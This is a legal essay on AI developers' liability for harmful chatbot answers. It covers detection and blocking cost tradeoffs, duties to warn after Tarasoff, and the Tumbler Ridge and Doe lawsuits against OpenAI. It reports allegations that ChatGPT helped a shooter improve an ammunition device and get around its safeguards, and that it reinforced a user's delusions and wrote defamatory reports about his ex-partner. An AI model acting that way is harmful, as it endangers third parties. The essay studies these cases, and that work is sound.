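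To return to the majority's example, the clinic developer resembles a carmaker that installed emergency-braking sensors but didn't connect them to the brakes. The comparison only partly favours the patient. If 28 of every 29 alarms were false, the carmaker would be right to leave the sensors unconnected, because stopping suddenly on a motorway can kill people. Whether the developer was right to deliver the answers depends on how much less harm a wrongly blocked answer does than a needless emergency stop.

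### What blocking and warning would cost

Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the injuries it would probably prevent. Suppose 2 per cent of the dangerous answers would cause an injury costing $50,000, and each harmless answer the developer blocks costs $5 in lost time and inconvenience. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example, and apply to all the medical answers the detector scores each month, not just the clinic group's.

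The detector flags 180 dangerous answers a month. If 2 per cent of these would each cause a $50,000 injury, blocking them would avoid 3.6 injuries on average, worth $180,000. Blocking every flagged answer would also block 4,999 harmless ones, at a cost of $24,995. The benefit is about seven times the cost, although only 3.5 per cent of the flagged answers are dangerous.

The developer could instead send each flag to clinic staff as an alert. If the staff overrode 90 per cent of the alerts, and were as likely to override a correct one as a false one, they would act on the alerts for 18 dangerous answers and avoid $18,000 in injuries, a tenth of what blocking would avoid.

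| Response | Dangerous answers stopped or acted on | Injury costs avoided each month | Cost each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every medical question | 200 | $200,000 | $4,999,000 |
| Block every flagged answer | 180 | $180,000 | $24,995 |
| Block answers that also fail the second check | 162 | $162,000 | About $1,250, plus the cost of running the check |
| Alert clinic staff, who override 90% | 18 | $18,000 | Staff time for 5,179 alerts |

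The first row shows why the detector matters to the design claim. Without the detector, the developer could eliminate dangerous answers only by refusing all medical questions, which would cost about 25 times as much as the injuries it would prevent. Courts would be unlikely to consider that a reasonable alternative.

Adding the second check described earlier would be slightly better overall than blocking every flagged answer, if it cost less than about $5,700 a month to run. The developer could also have a pharmacist read the answers that fail both checks, so that patients would eventually receive the harmless ones.

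The figure for alerts may be too pessimistic. Staff who recognised every false alarm would override 96.5 per cent of the alerts and still catch every dangerous answer the detector flagged. Trained staff should do better than chance, especially with a mistake as well known as the one about warfarin and ibuprofen. If they acted on half of the correct alerts, they would avoid $90,000. A developer that relies on alerts should therefore find out which ones staff override, as Nanji and colleagues did, instead of citing or dismissing the overall rate.

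Unlike a block, a caution lets the patient read the harmless answers that get flagged. Blocking every flagged answer produces a net benefit of about $155,000 a month. To match that, a caution would have to prevent 86 per cent of the injuries from flagged answers, even if it cost nothing. The experiments on AI disclaimers do not suggest that people heed them that reliably. If flags with higher scores proved more accurate, the developer could block the highest-scoring answers and attach a caution to the other flagged ones.

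These results depend on the assumptions, but blocking would remain worthwhile until either the cost of a wrongly blocked answer rose from $5 to $36 or the share of dangerous answers that cause an injury fell from 2 per cent to about 0.28 per cent.

The result is more sensitive to injuries caused by blocking. The benefit would disappear if one in every 1,600 wrongly blocked answers led to a $50,000 injury, perhaps because a patient went without a drug she needed. The developer could test for this by blocking a random half of the flagged answers, sending those patients to a pharmacist at once, and having clinicians follow up both groups. But the developer would need strong safeguards for the patients who still received flagged answers, and could not ethically let an answer through once a pharmacist had confirmed it was dangerous.

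## Decide whether detection requires action to protect other people

Blocking the warfarin answer would have protected the person who asked for it. When a conversation suggests that the user is going to hurt someone else, withholding an answer may do little good, because the user can carry on without the chatbot. The developer could also restrict the user's account, warn the person threatened or call the police. These steps require the developer to know more than withholding an answer does, and most do more damage if the developer is wrong.

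| Response | What the developer needs to know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | That the answer is dangerous | The user loses one answer |
| Restrict or close the account | That the user is likely to misuse the service | An innocent user loses the service |
| Warn a possible victim | Who the victim is and how to reach them | The warning frightens someone needlessly and exposes a private conversation |
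| Call the police | Who the user is, and why the threat seems real | Police may question, search or arrest an innocent person |

The legal basis also changes when a user plans violence, because the danger comes mainly from the user rather than the model's answer. Under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the victim must show either that a special relationship creates a duty or that the company's own conduct made the danger worse.

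### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known special relationship of this kind comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Lior (2026) recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill a woman they could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed confinement and notified the campus police, who thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her.

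Tarasoff's parents sued both the clinicians and the police. The court held that therapists who realise, or ought to realise, that a patient is seriously dangerous to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, even though the therapist had none with Tarasoff. The campus police had also known about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn her because they had no special relationship with her or the patient. Knowing about the threat did not by itself create a duty, so the case counts against basing a duty on detection alone.

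California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Under the current version, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow it without requiring it, and four have not recognised the duty in any form.

### What OpenAI admits about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

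OpenAI admitted the main events in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report her, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

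In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). He did not concede in the apology that the law required OpenAI to call the police.

OpenAI has also loosened its criteria for contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who pose an imminent risk but have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. She wrote that the company had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect.

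The date OpenAI adopted the new criteria could matter at trial. If it was before the shooting, the families can ask why OpenAI did not apply the criteria to accounts it had already flagged. The usual limits on evidence of later safety measures would not cover a change made before anyone was hurt. Solomon has since said that OpenAI will review old flags under the new criteria, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this.

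### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs' version of the June 2025 decision is much more damaging. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Complaints from September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation. OPB reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told NPR that public relations played no part in the original decision and that it was "absolutely false" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, was involved.

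If trained reviewers thought the threat was credible and executives overruled them, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted violence. If the reviewers disagreed among themselves, the company can more easily defend its decision as a reasonable judgement in a hard case.

Other allegations concern what ChatGPT told her. One complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". The magazine Mother Jones has published what it reports are parts of her conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes passages in which the chatbot praises an ammunition device she had made, suggests improvements, and advises her on how to get around its safeguards. If the full records confirm this, the plaintiffs will not have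 to rely entirely on a duty to report. They can argue, as the clinic's patient can, that OpenAI's own product increased the danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a catastrophic brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families, including hers, sued in the United States in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation.

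The province filed its own suit on 21 September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province will have to show what the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would probably have done after such a call. In *Tarasoff*, the doctors did notify the police, who let Poddar go.

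In September, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. It said that the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They also argued that the province's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reports.

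Which country's law applies could affect whether OpenAI had a duty at all. *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian courts. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) finds no clear legal framework in Canada that requires AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. By contrast, banks must report transactions linked to money laundering.

In November, OpenAI and Altman argued that all 41 suits should fail wherever the plaintiffs bring them, because neither defendant had a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The defendants replied that neither they nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

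That reply answers a claim under California's statute well, because the statute covers only psychotherapists. It answers the reasoning in *Tarasoff* less completely, because the court based the duty on a relationship nine years before the statute existed, and courts can recognise new relationships. Still, OpenAI has the better argument under existing law. A therapist meets the patient, is trained to assess danger and can often seek the patient's confinement, while OpenAI's reviewers had a written record and the power to close an account.

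The defendants also argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. If the judge agrees, claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar will be harder to win. But this defense applies less well to the claim that OpenAI's staff should have called the police, because that claim is about the staff's failure to act.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and a separate process for the parts about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep them all secret. According to The Canadian Press, she noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The conversations should help show what the reviewers could have seen in June 2025, but not whether the law required them to act on it. News reports up to 5 December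 mention no ruling on whether the suits can go ahead.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in a California state court in April 2026, the plaintiff alleges that the company knew exactly who was in danger. She alleges that ChatGPT convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. ChatGPT also allegedly wrote dozens of reports, styled as psychological assessments, that portrayed her as abusive. He sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

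Doe alleges that OpenAI received three warnings about him in 2025, of which only the last came from her:

- **The automated flag.** On 28 August, OpenAI closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, but restored the account the next day and apologised.
- **His own emails.** Over the following days, he sent OpenAI's safety team a series of increasingly disordered messages. One linked to a ChatGPT report that gave Doe's full name.
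- **Doe's report.** On 13 November, she told OpenAI that he was stalking her, gave his name and email address, and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, never followed up.

He went on to threaten her life. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

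Doe's own report is better evidence than the flag because the report identified the user, the victim and the harm. The flag concerned weapons, whereas Doe complains mainly of stalking and threats. Judge Seeborg's comment in the Soelberg case, that knowing of one risk may not mean knowing of another, would help OpenAI. Doe also alleges that the account a reviewer restored in August contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But she did not have the chat records when she sued, and she knows those titles from a screenshot the user sent her on 25 September. The reviewer may not have seen them.

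Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for supplying something dangerous to someone they should know is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim suits her case because it concerns OpenAI's own decisions to restore his access and leave it in place. She would not have to prove that OpenAI had a general duty to rescue her, but she would have to persuade the court that access to a chatbot can be dangerous in the way a car can.

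On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, and to give the man's conversations to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November. The order was a temporary emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty. Since the account was already suspended, the block required almost nothing more of the company.

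### A narrow duty for flagged and reviewed threats

Lior argues that courts should adapt *Tarasoff* to AI companies, starting with a narrow duty to protect or warn when automated systems flag a conversation as potentially dangerous. Lior considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because people also reviewed the flagged content. Lior reasons that *Tarasoff* concerned a therapist who had a particular responsibility for a patient and special knowledge of the danger the patient posed, and that an AI company can have similar knowledge about a user. A court could then ask whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

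This proposal is much more convincing when a person has reviewed the flagged content. A reviewer who concludes that a threat is credible has made a judgment close to a therapist's, while a flag only gives someone a reason to look. Lior also suggests that Google's 38 alleged flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account could support a duty to restrict his access or alert someone. But if flags that nobody had read were enough to create this duty, it would cover far more people.

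Even trained psychotherapists find violence hard to predict, as Lior acknowledges, and a reviewer with a transcript usually knows less than a therapist who has met the patient. A court could therefore impose the duty only after a reviewer has judged a threat credible. The company would then have to respond reasonably to its own conclusion, but would not have to foresee every attack. But it would owe no duty if its reviewer carelessly missed an obvious threat. *Tarasoff* covers therapists who should have recognised a danger, but it judges them by the standards of an established profession, and AI companies' reviewers do not yet have comparable standards.

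The number of users is a bigger problem. A therapist has a limited number of patients, whereas O'Leary refers to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. If a company had 500 million users and its reviewers wrongly reported one in 100,000, police would receive 5,000 false reports. Because real attackers are rare, false reports could easily outnumber correct ones, as false alarms outnumber correct flags in the clinic example. Armed officers would go to some innocent people's homes, and police might miss a real threat among the false reports. A company that could be sued for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, would have a strong incentive to report any user it worried about.

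Users lose privacy before anyone contacts the police, because a person has to read the conversation first. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Lior argues that a duty to protect others is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because the companies have weaker confidentiality rules. Lior is right about the law, but users may still confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist. If they expect it to report them, some will stop talking about violent thoughts they would never act on and lose a chance to get help.

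Stronger confidentiality would not necessarily rule out a duty to protect other people. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), a founder of OpenAI has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same protection as conversations with therapists. Ryan Calo, the lab's co-director, replies that this protection does not necessarily apply when harm is pending. The US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers can disclose users' messages, has an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

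Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users and pass sensitive information to the authorities, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. A duty to report threats that reviewers have already found is easier to defend than a duty to search every conversation for them.

Many cases also have no identifiable victim. Poddar's doctors could tell that he meant Tarasoff, and Doe named herself, but a user may talk about shooting people without mentioning whom or where. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the conversations mentioned the school.

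The lack of an identifiable victim matters most for a duty to warn victims. Police can investigate a suspect without knowing the intended target, and a company can close an account with even less information. A court that adopts Lior's proposal should therefore require more of a company the more it knows. Once a reviewer finds a credible threat of serious violence, the company should at least restrict the account. It should call the police if it also knows enough for them to find the user, and try to warn the victim if the conversation identifies one. On the facts alleged, Doe has a strong case that OpenAI should have restricted the account after her report. The case for requiring a call to the police about Van Rootselaar depends much more on what the reviewers concluded.

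### When only the deployer knows who the user is

OpenAI supplied ChatGPT directly to users, so it held both the conversations and the account details. When users reach a model through a deployer, the developer may have the conversations without knowing who wrote them.

Suppose a patient tells the clinics' medication assistant that he is going to poison his wife. The developer's detector flags the message, and a reviewer believes him. The developer knows only that the message came from the clinic group's software. The clinic group has his name and address, and his wife may be a patient too, but it has not seen the flag.

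The developer cannot warn the wife, so reasonable care would mean contacting the clinic group at once and sending it the message and the reviewer's assessment. The clinic group could then identify the patient, check his record and decide whether to call the police or warn her. Its clinicians may also have duties under their state's version of *Tarasoff*. The developer should review the flag before passing it on, because a false accusation of planning a murder could ruin a patient's relationship with his doctor, while a false alarm about ibuprofen wastes only a few minutes.

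The developer would have the same difficulty restricting his access. It could end that conversation, but it could not prevent him from starting another unless the clinic group's software sent a user identifier with each question. Cutting off the clinic group would stop him, but it would also block every other patient at its 30 clinics.

Sometimes only the developer knows the user's identity. If people sign in to a small companion app through their accounts with the developer, the app's owner may see only a nickname, while the developer has a name and payment details. Telling the app's owner about a threat would then achieve little, so the developer should contact the police itself.

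If a deployer chooses a zero data retention contract for an emotional support service and keeps the conversations itself, it is the only company that can review them later, so it should have its own way of finding and assessing threats.

A deployer may also be unable to help or may not answer. The hardware shop has nobody who can assess a threat and may know little about who uses its chatbot. If the developer finds a credible and urgent threat on the shop's chatbot, or if the clinic group does not reply in time, the developer should give the police the message and the name of the business that might be able to trace the user.

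## Check that the duty does not reward developers for not looking

A developer could avoid most of these duties by never running a detector. If the clinic developer is liable because its system flagged the warfarin answer, it could protect itself against similar claims by switching the system off. The developer would also save money, but later patients would receive the same dangerous answers and have no stored flag to show a court.

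The objection that a duty rewards developers for not looking is strongest if detection alone creates the duty. It is weaker if the duty comes from writing the answer, because a developer without a detector still owes ordinary care. Even then, a developer that looks for harm less often leaves less evidence, and stored flags may be a patient's best evidence. Wal-Mart raised a similar objection in *Happel* and lost. However, a pharmacy has other reasons to ask about allergies, whereas a developer doesn't need a detector for its model to answer questions.

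### CompuServe, Prodigy and Congress

American courts created this incentive for online services in the 1990s. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a business called Cubby sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in Rumorville, a newsletter in its journalism forum. CompuServe had hired another company to manage the forum and had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared. The judge compared CompuServe to "a public library, book store, or newsstand" (reprinted in EFF's *The CompuServe Case*, 1992), so it was liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements. According to Internet Library, Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe did, so CompuServe won.

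Prodigy, CompuServe's rival, sold itself as a family service. It used software to screen every post for offensive language and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In 1994, an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher, and so faced greater liability than CompuServe, because it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". The court counted the screening software against Prodigy even though it could not have recognised a libel.

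Ain anticipated the objection that his ruling would lead other services to stop moderating. He replied that the objection wrongly assumed "the market will refuse to compensate a network for its increased control". Some clinics would pay more for a model with a good detector. But a clinic group cannot easily compare detectors it never sees, and most of the harm from a bad detector falls on patients, who do not choose the supplier.

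Congress rejected Ain's approach in 1996 by passing Section 230. Senator Josh Hawley (2026) argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court that Congress removed only the liability of publishers, not that of distributors such as bookshops. Under that reading, the CompuServe standard would have survived. The Court declined to hear the case. Section 230 probably does not cover answers that a developer's own model writes, so AI developers could still face Prodigy's problem.

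### What the clinic developer would pay

The clinic figures show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the detector costs $20,000 a month to run. As before, each wrongly blocked answer costs $5, and each dangerous answer costs $1,000 on average because 2 per cent of them cause a $50,000 injury. The table gives the developer's monthly costs under three liability rules.

| Developer's choice | Liable only for what it detected | Liable for what a reasonable detector would catch | Liable for every dangerous answer |
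|---|---|---|---|
| Run no detector | $0 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Run the detector but deliver flagged answers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Run the detector and block flagged answers | $44,995 | $44,995 | $64,995 |

If the developer is liable only for what it detected, its cheapest choice is to detect nothing. This avoids the $44,995 cost of blocking, which includes $20,000 for the detector and $24,995 for blocking 4,999 harmless answers. The developer could also keep the detector but raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99, so that few answers count as detected.

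If the developer is liable for what a reasonable detector would catch, running no detector costs it $180,000, and blocking becomes by far the cheapest choice. This assumes that a reasonable detector would perform like the one in the example, and that the developer pays nothing for the 20 dangerous answers the detector would miss. The last column adds $20,000 for those answers, and blocking is still the cheapest choice.

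The figures also assume that the developer bears the whole cost of wrongly blocked answers, perhaps through lost customers, and that every injured patient recovers in full from the developer. The last assumption is the least realistic, because some patients will never connect an injury with the assistant's answer and others will not sue. If patients recovered less than about a quarter of their losses under the reasonable-detector rule, running no detector would again be cheaper for the developer than blocking. A legislature that expected few patients to sue might therefore need to add fines or inspections.

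Concern for their reputation could make developers more willing to look for harmful output than the table suggests. Many already run detectors without a clear legal duty. But this concern gives them more reason to detect scandals, such as help with a bomb, than a wrong answer about ibuprofen that may never make the news.

### Liability for what a reasonable detector would have caught

The reasonable-detector rule extends the reasoning in *Ortega*, where a store could be liable for a spill that a reasonable inspection would have found. A precedent for equipment is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeal about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios on which to hear the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Likewise, an AI developer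 could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors ran no detector.

English defamation law does something similar by statute. The Defamation Act 1996, quoted in *Godfrey v Demon*, gives a defence to a defendant who did not write, edit or publish the statement. The defendant must not have known or had reason to believe that it was helping to publish a libel, and it must also have taken reasonable care.

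To apply the rule to the clinic case, a court would ask which detectors were available on the day of the answer, what they cost and how well they worked on medical questions. If the patient or the clinic group had kept the conversation, an expert could then run a suitable detector on it, so the developer would gain little by deleting its own scores.

Courts may struggle to make this judgment because published tests use different material and detectors improve quickly. After an injury, an expert can also search for a detector and threshold that happen to catch the disputed answer. To prevent this, the court should make each side choose its detector and threshold using a sample of ordinary traffic, before anyone runs the detector on that answer. If courts still cannot make the judgment reliably, holding developers liable for every dangerous answer would remove the need for it, but developers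 would then pay even for mistakes that no existing detector could catch.

The rule could also price out small developers if courts expected all of them to run the same detector. The model of a developer that supplied only the clinic group would write 100,000 answers a month. The detector would stop about 18 dangerous ones, preventing $18,000 in injuries, but would cost about $22,500, including the cost of wrongly blocked answers. At these rates, the detector is worthwhile only above about 129,000 medical answers a month. A court should therefore not find a developer careless merely for lacking this detector. It could still expect a small developer to share a detector with others, buy a cheaper one or keep its model out of medicine.

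A developer may block too many answers if it pays for injuries but patients bear most of the cost of refusals. Suppose that a lower threshold would catch 190 of the 200 dangerous answers but wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones. It would prevent another $10,000 in injuries but add about $75,000 in costs from blocked answers. A developer that knew a court would accept the 0.80 threshold as reasonable would have no legal reason to lower it, but one that was unsure might do so to be safe.

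The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, describes a similar effect with child sexual abuse material. A service that leaves such material up after a complaint risks criminal liability, so he says it will remove virtually everything people report, including material that may be lawful. Courts can reduce this pressure by counting the harm from blocking when they decide what was reasonable, and by accepting any threshold that a careful developer could have chosen.

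### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness lets a court treat a company as knowing something it deliberately avoided finding out. The leading US case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer copied a deep fryer that SEB had patented, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and even recklessness are not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the case was the first in which the Court held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge.

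Suppose the clinic developer reviewed 500 flags, found 17 dangerous answers, and switched off the detector to avoid creating more records. It would have believed that dangerous answers were reaching patients and deliberately avoided learning which ones. That could prove it knew about the general problem, but it would not prove it knew about the warfarin answer, because any one answer had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous.

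A developer that never built a detector would be harder to hold responsible, because doing nothing may not count as a deliberate action. The patient would also need evidence of motive, such as an email advising staff to stop looking because of lawsuits. A developer that stopped looking for privacy reasons, or because the detector worked badly, would have a good defense.

Lior warns that an overbroad duty could encourage AI companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to refuse to excuse wilful blindness where there is clear evidence of serious harm. That is reasonable for a company that shuts down a working detector, but the wilful blindness doctrine is too narrow to make other companies build one. The patient does not need the doctrine in negligence, where constructive knowledge is enough. It would help her more with claims that require actual knowledge, such as aiding and abetting.

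### Protection for voluntary checks

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses Prodigy's problem. Under the Act, a company that hosts users' content is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it knows. Article 7 provides that a company does not lose this protection solely because it voluntarily checks for such material in good faith and with care. Without that rule, a company might fear that checking would count as taking too active a role. A check can still give the company knowledge of particular illegal material, and it must then act.

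The article probably does not protect the clinic developer, because the Act's exemptions cover information that users provide, not answers that the developer's model writes. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for AI, so that running a detector would not by itself create a duty or prove carelessness. The rule should not protect a developer that advertises its checks and then ignores the results, since *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* shows why advertising them can itself create a duty.

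But this protection would not give the clinic developer a reason to check for harmful answers. If it were still liable for flagged answers it delivered, its costs would be the same as in the first column of the table. Even with complete immunity, it would pay $20,000 for a detector when it could pay nothing. Protection for voluntary checks therefore works best alongside liability for harmful answers that a reasonable detector would catch.

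A legislature could also protect developers from liability for a short period while they fix problems their own voluntary tests reveal. This would encourage a developer to review a sample of flags instead of avoiding bad news. But a patient injured during that period might have no claim, so the protection should not cover a danger the developer could remove at once, for example by blocking the highest-scoring answers.

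### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires online companies to report apparent offences involving child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of them. The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. But the statute expressly does not require companies to monitor users or scan for offences.

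*Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025) shows how a duty that depends on actual knowledge can reward a company for not looking. Two victims alleged that Twitter had told them it had reviewed abuse material but did not report it promptly. The Ninth Circuit let their claims over the delay go ahead despite Section 230. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* explains that the claims required Twitter to report material only once it had actual knowledge of it, and did not require it to search its platform.

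Apple, by contrast, developed a tool called NeuralHash to recognise known abuse images but decided not to use it on its iCloud storage service. Victims sued over that decision. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise dismissed their case under Section 230 in July 2026. Apple had not breached the reporting duty either, because it had never identified the images. Wise was troubled by the result and urged lawmakers to pass a law requiring companies to act if they wanted them to do so.

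Apple may have had reasons for its decision other than avoiding liability. Goldman defends it on privacy grounds, arguing that hostile governments and other bad actors could exploit forced scanning of private files. Requiring searches also raises a constitutional problem, because US courts may treat a search that the government compels a company to carry out as the government's own, and exclude the evidence if there was no warrant. These concerns apply less to a detector that checks a developer's own medical answers and sends nothing to the police, although it may still read the patient's question.

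Companies vary widely in how hard they look. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five supplied more than 75 per cent of company reports. Only 78 companies used NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints for recognising known abuse images. Some of the others may host no images, have found nothing or use another list. The West Virginia Attorney General, who is suing Apple, says the company made 267 reports in 2023, compared with Google's 1.47 million. The two companies' services differ, but such a large gap probably also reflects how hard each looked.

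Some companies do search without being required to. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. Growing use of its products may explain part of that rise.

A reporting duty does seem to get companies to report information they already have or can easily get. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. NCMEC received 62,891 trafficking reports in the first half of 2025, up from 5,976 a year earlier, and attributes the rise to the new law.

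But filing more reports does not always help. Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning the data it used to train AI models. NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that police could act on none of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* records Amazon's statement that it had deliberately set a low threshold, which produced many false positives. The reports also did not include the files. Section 2258A leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion", so a company can meet the duty with reports that help nobody. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

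A similar duty in medicine could require the clinic developer to tell the clinic group about every answer that a reviewer had confirmed was dangerous. This would be useful and take little effort, but a developer with no detector or reviewers would have little to report. If the duty also covered unreviewed flags, the developer could send all 518 a month without the scores or conversations, and the clinic group would be unable to find the 18 that mattered. The law should therefore specify what a report must contain, and should not rely on a reporting duty to make developers look for dangerous answers.

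### Downloadable models

None of these rules can make a developer monitor a downloaded model, because the developer never receives the model's answers. If a reasonable-detector rule applied only to models the developer hosts, it could encourage the developer to offer downloads instead, to avoid both the $20,000 running cost and the liability.

Releasing a model for download has legitimate advantages, including privacy, since a clinic can keep patients' questions on its own computers. A court should not treat such a release as wilful blindness just because it prevents monitoring, but it can ask what a reasonable developer would have done beforehand. The developer could have tested the model on common drug combinations, published the error rates and supplied a detector for customers to run themselves, as Meta does with Llama Guard. The clinic group could then have blocked the warfarin answer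 without sending the conversation to anyone, although the developer could not have stopped the group from switching the detector off.

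## Divide the duty between developer and deployer

A clinic group that downloads a model can check every answer itself, while one that buys access through an interface depends partly on what the developer shares. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Most of these rules depend on who controls the system or has the expertise to judge its output, and few depend directly on who could detect the harm.

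### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The clinic group may have become the provider by giving a general model a medical purpose, if its assistant counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

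The original developer then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. Under amendments from July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". If the developer knew from its flags that the model often misjudged drug combinations, it would have to tell the clinic group, but it would not have to send the score for each answer.

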